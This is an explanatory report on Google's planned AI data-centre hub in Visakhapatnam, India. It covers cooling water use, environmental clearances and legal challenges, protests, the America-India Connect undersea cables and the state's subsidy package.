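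In an evaporative system, warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates. Evaporating one litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, which works out at about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a site that shed a full gigawatt by evaporation would consume about 36 million litres a day, half of the city's present shortfall. Actual use varies with design, and Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) gives a range from zero to more than 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

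Air cooling works like a car radiator. A sealed loop of liquid carries the heat to outdoor coils, and fans blow air across them. The loop needs filling only once, so air cooling consumes almost no water, but it usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. When the outside air is warmer than the liquid needs to be, refrigeration compressors have to provide the cooling that evaporation would otherwise provide. Visakhapatnam is hot for most of the year, so fans alone will rarely be enough. But its humidity also makes evaporation less effective, which narrows the gap in electricity use between the two methods.

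The extra electricity used for air cooling raises the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its servers. Sharad Agarwal, the chief executive of Sify, told Mongabay India that the ratio in India used to be close to 2 and was heading towards 1.3. If air cooling raised the ratio from 1.2 to 1.3, a site with 770 megawatts of servers would draw about 1,000 megawatts instead of 924.

Generating the extra electricity also uses water, as a water-policy scholar pointed out in Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst*, because many power stations need it for cooling. India allows newer coal stations to use about 3 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the additional 77 megawatts came entirely from such stations, they would use up to 5.5 million litres a day, far less than the 36 million that air cooling saves. Much of that water would also come from outside Visakhapatnam.

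### What Google found and promised

Google found that the local watershed, the land that drains into the same streams and reservoirs, was under pressure, and this shaped its choice of air cooling "from the outset", Smith told AFP in Gulf News' *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests*. Smith said independent assessments of water, power, ecology and noise take place 12 to 24 months before a project begins. Google's finding about the watershed is credible, since Visakhapatnam district had the least available groundwater in the state in April 2026, about 60 billion litres, according to Mongabay India.

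Like Google, Microsoft (2025) plans to use air-cooled chillers in its Indian data centres, and says the centres will use no water for cooling.

The campuses will still need fresh water for purposes other than cooling. For that water, Smith cited Google's commitment to replenish, by 2030, 120% of the fresh water it consumes across its operations. Companies usually replenish water by paying for projects such as restoring wetlands or repairing leaking pipes.

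Google could meet its company-wide 120% replenishment target through projects on other continents, without returning any water to Visakhapatnam. Its data centres consumed about 31 billion litres in 2024, and the clearance papers for the three Visakhapatnam campuses imply about 0.25 billion litres of fresh water a year, less than 1% of that. Timing also matters, because water that soaks into the ground during the monsoon may not help a reservoir that runs dry before the next one.

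Google's local watershed programme is more relevant to residents. Google is working with Sponge Collaborative, a planning and design practice, on a plan to address "hydrological stress and coastal sensitivities near the campuses". The plan includes restoring ecosystems, building reverse-osmosis plants to filter water, and installing "Water ATMs" to dispense drinking water. The plants and dispensers would make existing water safer to drink but would not add to the supply. Restored land could add to it by holding more rain, but Google's summary of the plan includes no target in litres.

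### The figures in the clearance papers

Large building projects in India need an environmental clearance before work starts. The State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA) cleared the Tarluvada and Rambilli campuses on 18 April 2026, ten days before the groundbreaking, and Adavivaram on 10 June. The applicants were Adani's project companies. The figures for Tarluvada and Rambilli come from The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. Those for Adavivaram come from the developer's environmental plan, as quoted in the Human Rights Forum's objection, *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*.

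| | Tarluvada and Rambilli | Adavivaram | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power requested | 1,626 MW | 512 MW | 2,138 MW |
| Fresh water per day | 446,000 litres | 246,000 litres | 692,000 litres |
| Recycled water per day | 55,000 litres | 61,000 litres | 116,000 litres |
| Water source | Rural water department | Rural water scheme | |
| Diesel generators | Over 350, about 971.5 MW | 104, about 279 MW | Over 450, about 1,250 MW |
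| Built-up area | About 149,000 sq m each | About 123,000 sq m | About 421,000 sq m |

The water figures fit Google's account. The three campuses would take 692,000 litres of fresh water a day, or 0.17% of what the city receives. The Human Rights Forum called the Adavivaram figure "implausible by orders of magnitude" for a 512-megawatt site. The figure would be implausible with cooling towers, which would need roughly 18 million litres a day at that load, but it is reasonable for air cooling. The total for the three campuses even looks high. At 45 litres per person a day, a common planning figure for Indian offices, it would supply about 15,000 workers, and Smith expects each facility to have only hundreds of specialist staff. The Adavivaram figure also covers gardening.

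The forum has a stronger case when it objects that the Adavivaram plan doesn't describe any cooling system. Mongabay India likewise found no operating water use listed in the Tarluvada clearance. The News Minute lists conditions on waste, effluent, solar panels on a third of the roof area and trees along the approach roads. None requires air cooling, so the only assurance of it seems to be Google's word. Switching to evaporative cooling later would require far more water, which the state would presumably have to agree to supply. Green Visakha, a local non-profit, is already worried about a state promise of "guaranteed" water for the project for 20 years.

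Both sets of papers name the rural drinking-water service as the water source, but in August the state told Reuters that the data centres would use no water meant for rural or residential purposes, and none from the reservoir beside Adavivaram. The state may have changed the plan after April. If so, the authority approved a source that the project no longer intends to use.

More than 450 diesel generators is a lot, even for a site this size. The Yotta data-centre park near Delhi has 30, totalling 67.5 megawatts, about a twentieth of the Vizag capacity. The Human Rights Forum says the Adavivaram generators alone would burn 110,000 litres of diesel an hour. They should run only during tests and power cuts, so yearly emissions may be modest, but the project must store large quantities of fuel near homes and forest.

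The generators also suggest that the hub will use less power than the 2,138 megawatts in the applications. They could carry 1,250 megawatts, which is much closer to the advertised gigawatt. The cost of the Adavivaram campus also suggests lower use. At the construction costs Adani has quoted to investors, Rs 17,700 crore would build about 245 megawatts, roughly half of the 512 requested for the campus.

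### Water for the whole cluster

Visakhapatnam's water problem looks much larger when the other planned data centres are included. Nara Lokesh, the state's information technology minister, said in August that 6.5 gigawatts of data centres around the city would need about 3 TMC of water a year, according to domain-b's *Andhra minister rejects concerns over Vizag data centres’ water use* (2026). A TMC is a thousand million cubic feet, or 28.3 billion litres, so they would need about 233 million litres a day. That is more than half of what the city now receives and over three times its shortfall.

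Lokesh gave the figure to reassure people and called the concerns deliberate misinformation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deliberate Misinformation on Vizag Data Centres' Environmental, Water Requirements* (2026). But 3 TMC for 6.5 gigawatts is about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the rate for a site that sheds all its heat by evaporation. The state must either expect most of the other data centres to use water cooling or have allowed a very wide margin. A proportional share for Google's gigawatt would be 36 million litres a day, about 44 times the amount in the clearance papers.

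The state plans to supply the cluster with water set aside for industry from Polavaram, a dam project on the Godavari river. This would avoid drawing on the city's existing sources if the water arrives before the data centres need it. The state's data-centre policy also promotes seawater cooling, which would save fresh water but require pipes and outlets on the coast.

### The sanctuary and the ten-kilometre rule

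The Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, in forested hills on the edge of the city, has leopards and pangolins. Adavivaram is the closest campus, 860 metres from the sanctuary's boundary by the developer's measurement. The first phase of Tarluvada is 1.53 kilometres away, and Rambilli is farther down the coast.

In 2017 the central government created a buffer around the sanctuary, called an eco-sensitive zone. The rules for such zones usually ban mining and polluting industries, restrict new commercial building and regulate tree felling. The Adavivaram site is about 450 metres outside the zone, so these limits don't apply to it. This is probably what the state meant when it told Reuters that the site was farther from the sanctuary than the law requires.

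The project's opponents rely on a different rule. India's 2006 regulations on environmental impact assessment sort projects into three groups:

| Category | Who decides | Full impact report | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Central government | Yes | Yes |
| B1 | State authority | Yes | Yes |
| B2 | State authority | No | No |

The SEIAA treated all three campuses as B2. But under the regulations' "General Condition", a category B project within 10 kilometres of a protected wildlife area moves up to category A. Adavivaram and Tarluvada are both well inside that distance. According to the Human Rights Forum, the developer answered "No" on the Adavivaram application form when asked whether the condition applied. Nobody disputes that the sanctuary is near, so the argument will probably be about whether the condition covers projects filed as ordinary buildings.

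India has no separate category for data centres, so the developer could file them as buildings. The category it used covers built-up areas of less than 150,000 square metres. Tarluvada and Rambilli are each about 149,000, and the three campuses together are nearly three times the limit. Sarma, the former power ministry head who campaigns against the project, objects that the authorities split one large project into parts, according to Free Press Journal's *How can Andhra provide millions of gallons a day*. The campuses share a customer, a state approval and an investment figure, so it is hard to defend assessing their effects separately, even though there are ordinary reasons to have a company for each campus, such as separate borrowing.

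The assessment was also quick. The developer applied for Tarluvada and Rambilli on 9 April, the state's expert committee discussed both the next day, and the clearances followed eight days later. The state issued an order on 17 April, before its own authority had ruled, promising to "facilitate" any clearance the campuses needed in connection with the sanctuary or the naval base near Rambilli.

The SEIAA accepted that most of the Tarluvada site falls within a reserve forest, but discounted this because a Survey of India map shows no forest there and the local forest officer had no objection. This reasoning is weak because "reserve forest" is a legal status that land can keep after its trees are gone. Sarma adds that a map cannot determine whether the land counts as forest under Indian law.

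Work at Adavivaram may also have started too early. The 2006 regulations let a developer secure its land before getting environmental clearance, but not prepare it for construction. Land clearing apparently began in February, four months before the campus had its environmental clearance. A Human Rights Forum team visited on 18 May and, in *Brazen Illegalities at Proposed Adavivaram Data Center*, called for a stop to all activity at the site. Ten days before the visit, the forest officer had given permission to clear growth on the 160 acres, but that permission does not replace an environmental clearance.

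### The High Court petition

Bolisetty Satyanarayana, who leads the water-conservation group Jal Biradari, is suing the state in the Andhra Pradesh High Court. His case is a public interest litigation, which an Indian citizen can bring without having suffered a personal loss. He wants the court to cancel the Adavivaram land allotment and environmental clearance, return the land to the Simhachalam temple and stop construction until there is a full impact assessment, according to The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026).

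He argues that the campus threatens the sanctuary and the catchment of the Mudasarlova reservoir, in a city that has had water crises since 2015. He also argues that the data centres won't store or process Indian data. This is his weakest point, since Google says the hub will serve its Indian users and store data locally.

On 3 August 2026, the court asked the state to respond. Three weeks later, according to Pratap's *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*, the state's lawyer told the judges that the state was exercising "care and caution" and acting within the law. The judges recorded that assurance in their order and expected written replies from the state and its agencies the following week. The News Minute also reported that the court told the state to ensure the project had all its clearances.

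The case was still open in mid-September, when Verma (2026) covered it in *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*. No report of a final ruling or of an order to stop construction had appeared by early December.

### The cases at the environmental tribunal

The National Green Tribunal, India's specialist environmental court, has at least four cases about the hub. The Human Rights Forum filed three of them and wants work to stop. It argues that the state cleared the project without properly assessing the effect of taking water from a rural drinking-water scheme. The state has replied publicly that the project won't use such water. If the tribunal accepts this, the forum could still argue that the State Environment Impact Assessment Authority never assessed the new source. By early December, the press had not reported a ruling in any of the forum's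 three cases.

Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, brought the fourth case, an appeal against the Adavivaram clearance. He is probably the same Gangarao who accused the project of fencing off city land. According to Thyagarajan's *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*, he says the campus is 750 metres from the sanctuary and argues that its location required an appraisal by the central government. He also disputes the forest officer's permission and says the authorities gave too little attention to noise, power and water.

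The appeal's most specific claim is that digging could block seven streams that feed the reservoir, which Ganga Rao says is immediately downhill from the site. He says the authorities did not commission an independent study of the catchment. The state has promised not to draw water from the reservoir, but a campus could still reduce the flow into it. Google addresses the claim more directly, saying that construction includes measures to preserve natural drainage and control erosion and runoff, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India data center projects backed by Amazon and Google-Adani opposed by residents*. A published catchment study would let outsiders check whether these measures are enough.

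Air cooling is noisy because it takes many large fans to move the heat. Google promises sound-dampening fans, barriers and planted buffers. The generators would add to the noise whenever they ran.

In October 2026, the tribunal asked the central government to respond to the appeal by Ganga Rao, who claims that the central government, not the state, should have assessed the campus. The tribunal set the next hearing for 26 October, but the outcome had not been reported by early December.

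Work continued at Tarluvada while the cases went on. A ruling for the opponents could send one or more campuses back for a full assessment and public hearings, which would threaten the 2028 opening. AFP reported that a Finnish authority had recently halted work at two Google data-centre sites until mandatory environmental assessments were complete.

### What the protesters want

The project's opponents have different aims. The Human Rights Forum wants the authorities to suspend the clearances, reclassify the campuses and hold public hearings in every affected village. At a Green Visakha meeting in July, speakers said they supported investment but wanted an independent review of the combined effects of all 6.5 gigawatts, according to Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push*. By October, activists were demanding a moratorium on new data centres throughout Andhra Pradesh until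 there was more evidence about their effects.

The water figures are the strongest support for the call for a combined review. Google's campuses would take very little water from the city if they stay air-cooled, but the cluster might need more than half as much water as the city receives today. Separate B2 clearances cannot address this combined demand because each covers only one site. A moratorium would also delay projects that use little water, but it would stop the state from committing to more data centres during the review.

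Marchers in Visakhapatnam, some of them children, have carried banners reading "We cannot drink data" and painted handcuffs on Google's logo. On 6 September the group Stop Vizag Data Centres held a convention that drew students and technology workers as well as long-standing campaigners. Sarma gave the main speech, on water. Jahnavi and Raju report in *At Vizag people's convention on AI data centres* that the Mudasarlova reservoir had nearly dried up by then. The region was short of rain and no campus had opened, so the hub cannot be blamed for much of that, but the shortage explains why residents distrust assurances about future supply.

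The state told Reuters that protest was a "democratic right" and that it would address any legitimate claim. But Jahnavi and Raju also reported that authorities had tried to remove social media posts opposing the data centres, and that police had detained left-wing leaders on their way to meet Dalit families who had lost land.

Opponents of data centres have had some success in local elections, though not against Google. On 4 and 5 November 2026, two farmers won seats in Bhogapuram, up the coast from Visakhapatnam, after campaigning against a data centre planned by Reliance, according to Meenakshi and Singaravel's *From US midterms to AP local body polls*. Both ran as independents, and no political party had been willing to take up the issue. Activists also tried to make data centres an issue in Visakhapatnam's city election.

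## Undersea cables and the fibre network

Most of the hub's traffic with other continents will travel through undersea cables. These cables carry 95–99% of internet traffic between continents, according to Business Standard's *An oceanic task* (2026). India's international cables come ashore at Mumbai, Chennai and three smaller southern ports, and none yet reaches Visakhapatnam.

### From the seabed to the data centre

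An undersea cable carries data as pulses of laser light in strands of glass about as thin as a hair. Each strand carries many colours of light at once, each a separate channel. The strands work in pairs, one for each direction. Glass absorbs a little of the light, so the cable has an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometres, powered from shore through a metal conductor inside the cable. In deep water the cable is about as thick as a garden hose. Near the coast, where anchors and fishing gear do the most damage, installers armour it with steel wire and usually bury it.

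At the beach, the cable enters an underground chamber and continues to a cable landing station, a secure building usually close to the shore. Equipment there powers the amplifiers and passes the data to fibres on land, which lead to data centres, telecoms companies and other cities.

### Why India depends on Mumbai

About 13 of India's 17 undersea cables land or converge off Mumbai, many of them along six kilometres of coast at Versova Beach. Business Standard reports that they carry around 95% of the country's international bandwidth. One dragged anchor or earthquake there could damage several cables at once. The concentration may increase, since five of the next seven cable systems will probably join the Mumbai cluster.

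When a cable breaks, network equipment redirects its traffic to other cables, often within seconds. Users notice little if those cables have spare capacity, but otherwise connections slow down for everyone using them until a ship finds the break, lifts both ends and joins them with a new piece of cable. India lacks its own repair ships and spare equipment, and cable operators need official clearance to bring a ship into sensitive waters.

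In January 2008, damage to two cables cut India's internet bandwidth by 50–60%. The loss disrupted banks and technology companies for about 48 hours, and speeds stayed low for two weeks. The breaks were near the Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, thousands of kilometres from Mumbai. A landing station at Visakhapatnam would have been little help if its cables had followed the same route to Europe.

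A third landing area therefore protects India best if its cables also take different routes across the sea. Both Visakhapatnam routes in Google's plan do so, avoiding Mumbai and the Red Sea. But the new cables could relieve Mumbai only if fibre on land had enough spare capacity to carry the traffic across the country. Visakhapatnam also has its own hazards, including cyclones such as Hudhud, which struck the city directly in 2014.

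### The America-India Connect routes

Google set out its cable plan, America-India Connect, on 18 February 2026. Quigley described three new undersea paths from India that will each join other Google cables on the way to the United States. He also mentioned four "strategic fiber-optic routes" but did not number them. They are probably the three new paths with their onward connections, plus the Red Sea route that Google was already developing.

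| New path from India | Cables it joins | Onward route to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam and Chennai to South Africa | Equiano, Nuvem | Around Africa to the east coast |
| Visakhapatnam to Singapore | Bosun, Tabua | Through Australia to the west coast |
| Mumbai to Western Australia | TalayLink, Honomoana | Around Australia to the west coast |
| No new path | Blue, Raman, Sol | From Mumbai through the Red Sea to the east coast |

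Google has not published the capacity, length or completion date of any of the new paths. Quigley referred only to "local partners" and did not name the companies that would make or lay the cables.

The closest comparison for the Indian cables' capacity is Google's Australian programme, which includes the Bosun cable. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Bosun subsea cable to link Darwin, Australia to Christmas Island* reports that the telecoms company Vocus would be able to supply an initial 20–30 terabits per second on each fibre pair. At 25 megabits per second per stream, 20 terabits per second is enough for about 800,000 people to watch 4K video at once. The new Indian cables could have more capacity, but an end-to-end route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity section.

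A rival cable gives a rough idea of how long Google's could take. Microsoft, the Singapore-based company Lightstorm and several partners are building I-2SEA between India, Malaysia and Singapore. The Next Web's *Microsoft joins Lightstorm-led consortium to build an India-Southeast Asia subsea cable* reports that they have roughly three years to survey the route, get permits and lay the cable, which should be ready in the last quarter of 2029. If Google's cables also took three years from their announcement in February, they would be ready in early 2029, several months after Naidu's date for opening the data centres. Google may have started its surveys before the announcement, so its cables could be ready sooner.

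*Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh*, a trade report from April 2026, gives July 2028 as the target for the three data-centre sites. It lists the cables as part of the project, but the target date does not apply to them. The first servers could run without the new cables by using land fibre to reach Indian users and the existing landing stations.

### Whether three cables will land at Visakhapatnam

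At the groundbreaking, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "three subsea cables landing in Visakhapatnam", according to Google Cloud. Google lists only two landing there. The Week's *Visakhapatnam set to become global data gateway* (2026) and Capacity's *Google unveils three new subsea cables to boost India-US AI connectivity* (2026) place the third on the west coast.

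Vaishnaw probably counted all three of Google's new Indian cables as landing in the same place. He may instead have been using an older version of the project, since the plan Andhra Pradesh approved in October 2025 also included three cables. Meta's planned Waterworth cable would bring the number at Visakhapatnam to three, but it is not part of Google's hub.

Google's Alexander Smith told Dhruvaraj that the project's cables would link India with Southeast Asia, Australia and Europe. In Deshmukh's summary of his August interview, Smith also named West Asia, with onward links to the United States.

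The two Visakhapatnam cables, with the cables they connect to, reach all of those destinations except West Asia. The Singapore cable reaches Southeast Asia directly and Australia through Bosun. The South Africa cable meets Equiano, which runs up the west side of Africa to Portugal, and Nuvem continues from there across the Atlantic. Data could reach Europe from Visakhapatnam without passing through the Red Sea, though by a much longer route. The Raman cable serves West Asia from Mumbai, so data from the hub would first have to cross India by land.

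Vaishnaw had also suggested a stop in the Andaman Islands, Indian territory on the far side of the Bay of Bengal. FinTech BizNews' *New Int'l Subsea Gateway To Connect With Google's 2 Mn Miles* (2025) quotes him as saying the islands could help Google connect to Southeast Asia and Australia. Quigley's list does not include a landing there.

### Airtel's landing station and the links inland

Airtel and Google will jointly set up the cable landing station, according to Airtel (2025). Airtel has already landed international cables at Mumbai and Chennai, and w.media's *Google breaks ground for US$ 15 billion India AI hub in Vishakhapatnam* describes it as leading the undersea part of the project.

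An industry blog post, *Google Announces Three New Indian Subsea Fibre Optic Cables* (2026), had suggested that Google would use the Indian company Sify instead, because Sify hosts Google's Blue-Raman cable in Mumbai. Airtel's statement is better evidence. Construction World's *Meta Picks Mumbai, Vizag for Global Subsea Cable Project* reports that Meta appointed Sify to land its Waterworth cable in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam under a $5 million contract.

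The state's October 2025 order offers Google's project up to 15 acres (about 61,000 square metres) for a landing station, in addition to the land for the campuses. Telangana Today's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22,000 cr incentives from Andhra* (2025) reports that the allotment depends on confirmation from Raiden, the project's proponent. The order therefore does not yet fix a site. In August 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *AP Secures Major Digital Project; Cable Landing Station At Vizag* (2026) still described the station as planned by Google.

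From the station, Airtel will build fibre around Visakhapatnam and to other cities. The local links matter because the hub has three separate campuses. Even 100 kilometres of fibre adds only about a millisecond to a signal's round trip, so servers at different campuses could keep copies of the same data almost synchronised.

According to Deshmukh, Smith described a "hub-and-spoke" network for the longer links, with high-capacity lines from Visakhapatnam to several of India's largest cities. The summary does not name the cities or give a date. If each city had only one line, an excavator could cut its link to the hub, so the network will also need alternative paths. One could run to Chennai. Quigley's wording suggests that the South Africa cable will connect the two ports, and the blog post gives the same interpretation.

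### How much delay a nearby data centre saves

Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Google has not said how long its Singapore cable will be, but I-2SEA is 3,600 kilometres long in total. Using that length for Visakhapatnam to Singapore gives:

- One way: 3,600 ÷ 200,000 = 0.018 seconds, or 18 milliseconds
- Round trip: 18 × 2 = 36 milliseconds

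This is probably a little too high, because the I-2SEA figure includes branches to more than one landing point. The straight-line distance is about 2,900 kilometres, so no cable could bring the round trip below 29 milliseconds. Network equipment at each end adds further delay.

Someone in Visakhapatnam who used the local hub instead of a data centre in Singapore would save nearly all of the 36 milliseconds. A user in Delhi, perhaps 2,000 kilometres from the hub by fibre, would still wait 20 milliseconds for each round trip. Google already has cloud regions in Delhi and Mumbai, and moving services from those regions to Visakhapatnam would slightly increase the delay for people in those cities.

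Voice tools have much to gain. In conversation, people often leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds before replying, and a saving of 36 milliseconds is nearly a fifth of that. Live translation has a similar limit. Programs that must wait for each response before sending the next request can gain even more. An AI agent that looked up 50 records one after another would save 1.8 seconds.

If a chatbot takes four seconds to write an answer, however, the trip to Singapore adds less than 1%. Distance also matters little for the eye screening that Smith gave as an example, because uploading a 5-megabyte photograph over a 10-megabit connection takes about four seconds wherever the server is. The distance to users makes no difference to training.

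The shorter delay does little for YouTube either, because a video player downloads several seconds ahead. Videos usually stop to buffer when the connection can't deliver data fast enough. A local copy helps if the video would otherwise travel through a crowded international cable, so Smith may be right about buffering even though the 36 milliseconds hardly matter.

The saving is much larger for any service that now responds to Indian users from servers in the United States. A 20,000-kilometre route adds 200 milliseconds to each round trip, which is as long as the pause between speakers in a conversation. Deccan Chronicle reported, without naming a source, that Google plans to use the hub for inference and cloud services rather than training large models.

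### What the $15 billion covers and who else can use it

Google announced in October 2025 that the $15 billion includes the Visakhapatnam gateway. The release for the April 2026 groundbreaking described the hub more broadly, as comprising the whole America-India Connect initiative. By that description, the pledge also covers the Mumbai–Australia cable, but Google has not explicitly confirmed this. The older cables that the new ones will join are separate projects.

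Google has not said how much the cables will cost, but they are unlikely to take up much of the budget. Construction World puts the cost of Blue-Raman at $400 million. Three cables at that price would cost $1.2 billion, or 8% of the pledge. Longer routes or more fibre pairs would raise the cost. Airtel has not said how much of the landing station and land fibre it will pay for.

Google says the gateway will strengthen India's "digital backbone" as well as its own services. That depends on whether other companies can use the cables, and Google has not published access terms. It could sell capacity or exchange it for space on other companies' cables. Vocus's role in Australia is a useful precedent, and Airtel, which runs one of India's largest mobile networks, would be an obvious first user. If Google kept the capacity for itself, other networks would benefit less, though they would still gain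 some room on existing cables if Google moved its own traffic off them.

I-2SEA's backers have been clearer about public access, which Deccan Chronicle reports will begin by the end of 2029. The newspaper describes the cable as a connection for Visakhapatnam, but Southeast Asia Infra's *Microsoft-led consortium to develop India-Singapore subsea cable system by 2029* places its landing stations at Machilipatnam, almost 300 kilometres down the coast, and South Chennai. The cable would add another landing area to India's network but would need land fibre to reach Google's hub.

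### The remaining permits and route risks

A foreign company needs a licensed Indian telecoms operator to land a cable in India, and Google is working with Airtel. The work at sea and on the beach needs permits separate from the environmental clearances for the three campuses, which were for buildings. By early December 2026, Google had not announced any cable permits, a site for the landing station or a contractor to lay the cables.

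The US and Indian governments are cooperating to secure and diversify undersea cables, according to Free Press Journal's *US, India Join Forces To Strengthen Global Undersea Cable Security* (September 2026). Their cooperation might help with approvals, but each cable must still get permission wherever it lands.

The Red Sea is the most troubled part of the wider network. Pham, in *FLAG on building more resilient routes between India and Europe*, reported that damaged cables there and delays to new ones were straining links between Asia and Europe. Google's Blue-Raman system was still unfinished in February 2026. The Visakhapatnam cables avoid the Red Sea, but the Singapore cable will have to approach one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, where ships' anchors are a constant danger to cables. If it broke, the South Africa cable could still carry traffic, but data for Singapore would have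 to go most of the way around the world or cross India to another landing station.

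## State subsidies and national tax relief

Besides land for the campuses and the cable landing station, Andhra Pradesh has offered Google's project discounts, refunds and exemptions worth up to Rs 22,002 crore, or about $2.5 billion. The state designed this package for the project alone. The national government has since added an income tax exemption, lasting until 2047, for any foreign company that uses Indian data centres and meets the conditions.

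### The items in the state package

The state issued the package in October 2025 as Government Order 40 of its information technology department. Raiden's approved partners can claim the incentives too, so part of the money may go to Adani and Airtel. The Week published passages of the order containing the overall cap and several of the smaller ones.

| Item | Terms | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 25% discount | None published |
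| Capital subsidy | 10% of the cost of plant and machinery, over 10 years | Rs 2,129 crore |
| Stamp duty and registration fees | Full exemption | None published |
| SGST on construction | Full refund for up to 10 years | Rs 2,245 crore |
| SGST on leasing | Refund for 10 years | About Rs 1,745 crore |
| Power discount | Rs 1 off each unit (kilowatt-hour) for up to 15 years | Rs 4,800 crore |
| Electricity duty, transmission and cross-subsidy charges | Full exemption for 15–20 years | None published |
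| Water | 25% discount for 10 years | None published |
| Whole package | | Rs 22,002 crore |

SGST is the state's share of India's goods and services tax. The two SGST refunds seem to have a combined total of Rs 3,990 crore, and the table's figure for leasing comes from that total. The refund of tax on leasing also suggests that the state expected Google to rent its buildings from the partners.

Caps make some of the subsidies much smaller than their headline rates suggest. The 10% capital subsidy would reach its cap once the project had installed Rs 21,290 crore of equipment, less than a quarter of the approved investment. If servers count as machinery, computing hardware for about 120 megawatts would be enough to reach that cap, at Epoch AI's prices. The construction refund would cover the state's 9% share of the standard 18% tax on about Rs 25,000 crore of spending, which is about a third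 of what Adani expects a full gigawatt of buildings to cost.

The published caps add up to Rs 10,919 crore, leaving Rs 11,083 crore, half the package, for everything else. The land discount can account for little of that. At Rs 1 crore an acre, twice what the state offered families at Tarluvada, a 25% discount on 480 acres would be worth Rs 120 crore. The water discount would be worth only a few crore over ten years if the campuses' water use is as low as stated in their clearance papers.

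Most of the remainder must therefore be the exemption from electricity charges. Spread over 15 years at a constant load of one gigawatt, Rs 11,083 crore comes to about Rs 0.84 per kilowatt-hour, a plausible total for the duty, the transmission charges and the cross-subsidy charges, which large customers pay when they buy power from someone other than the local utility. If so, roughly 70% of the package is help with electricity.

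According to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*, an Andhra Pradesh official said that Google would build its own renewable energy project without state or national incentives. That is hard to reconcile with the package, which exempts the project from cross-subsidy charges on renewable power.

The cap of Rs 22,002 crore is 25% of the Rs 87,520 crore investment that the state approved. It is about 17% of Google's $15 billion, and 10% of the $25 billion total if Adani's money is in addition to Google's. The package is worth less than its face value because the state will provide it over many years. If the state paid it evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about Rs 12,600 crore today at an illustrative discount rate of 8%, or 14% of the approved investment.

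### How long the power discount would last

At a constant load of 1 gigawatt, the hub would use 8.76 billion units of electricity annually, so a discount of Rs 1 a unit would cost Rs 876 crore a year. The discount would reach its Rs 4,800 crore cap after about five and a half years, not fifteen. Industrial customers pay around Rs 5–7 a unit, so the discount would cut the price by roughly 15–20% while it lasted.

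The cap would last somewhat longer if the campuses filled gradually. If the load averaged 200 megawatts in the first year and rose by 200 megawatts a year, reaching a gigawatt in the fifth, the cap would last about seven and a half years. That would be until early 2036 if the hub opened on Naidu's date in August 2028.

Under the order, the discount runs for the first ten years of operation, and for five more if the project reaches its proposed investment and capacity. But money would remain under the cap after ten years only if the load had averaged less than about 550 megawatts. A hub that filled up quickly would reach the cap before the extension began, so the extension gives Google little reason to build faster.

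If Google uses its planned distribution licence to buy directly from power producers, it won't pay a local utility's tariff, so the state can't deduct the Rs 1 discount from it. The state could pay the same amount in cash, or the discount could lapse for that electricity. Neither side has said which will happen.

### When the state pays and what it can ask for in return

The land discount applies when the state sells or leases each site, and the stamp duty exemption applies when the parties register the deeds. SGST refunds follow construction spending and stop after ten years or at full capacity, whichever comes first. The electricity and water incentives can begin only once the campuses are operating, so nearly all of that help will come after 2028.

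Officials said the state would pay the operating incentives over a decade as the project met milestones, and could extend them if it kept performing well, according to The Week. Many of the incentives also limit the state's risk without a special condition, because they scale with the project. If Google builds less, it will use less electricity and get a smaller discount.

The capital subsidy protects the state less well because its cap is low relative to the plan. A project that stopped at 400 megawatts, the capacity Google has ordered from AdaniConneX, could probably still collect the full Rs 2,129 crore. It would also have received its land discount and stamp duty exemption.

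The published parts of the order include a warning of action against Raiden over delays, but no clawback clause requiring the company to repay incentives if it left early or built too little. The state could still withhold future payments, which may be enough of a threat while most of the package is unpaid, but that threat will weaken as payments approach their caps.

An earlier Adani project in Visakhapatnam had firmer deadlines on paper. The state required Adani Enterprises to start operating a data-centre and business park at Madhurawada within three years of receiving the land and to finish it within seven, according to Yo! Vizag's *AP govt announces incentives for Adani Enterprises data centre in Vizag*. But the same order extended the project's timeline, so deadlines may not constrain a project much when the state wants it to go ahead.

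### Cash payments and forgone revenue

The capital subsidy is a cash payment that the state must fund from taxes or borrowing. An SGST refund is also a payment, but it returns tax that the project has generated. With stamp duty and electricity duty, the state does not collect the money.

Forgone tax is a loss to Andhra Pradesh only if Google would have built at Visakhapatnam without the incentives. If the company would otherwise have gone to another state, Andhra Pradesh would never have collected that tax. Nobody outside Google knows how much the incentives affected the choice of site.

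Exemptions from service charges are different because the service still costs money to provide. The state's transmission company must maintain its lines even if Google pays nothing to use them, so either the state budget or other customers will have to cover Google's share. The Rs 1 discount on power has the same problem, since the utility must either be compensated or make a loss.

### The tax risk that India removed

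The national measure concerns income tax. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or factory. Foreign technology companies have often risked creating one by putting servers in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*.

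Suppose a foreign cloud company earns $100 million in profit from customers in Indonesia whose software runs on servers at Visakhapatnam. If Indian tax officials treated the servers as a permanent establishment and attributed a fifth of the profit to them, India could tax $20 million of it. Foreign companies pay a rate of about 35%, so the bill would be about $7 million. The company might also face years of litigation over the share attributed to the servers.

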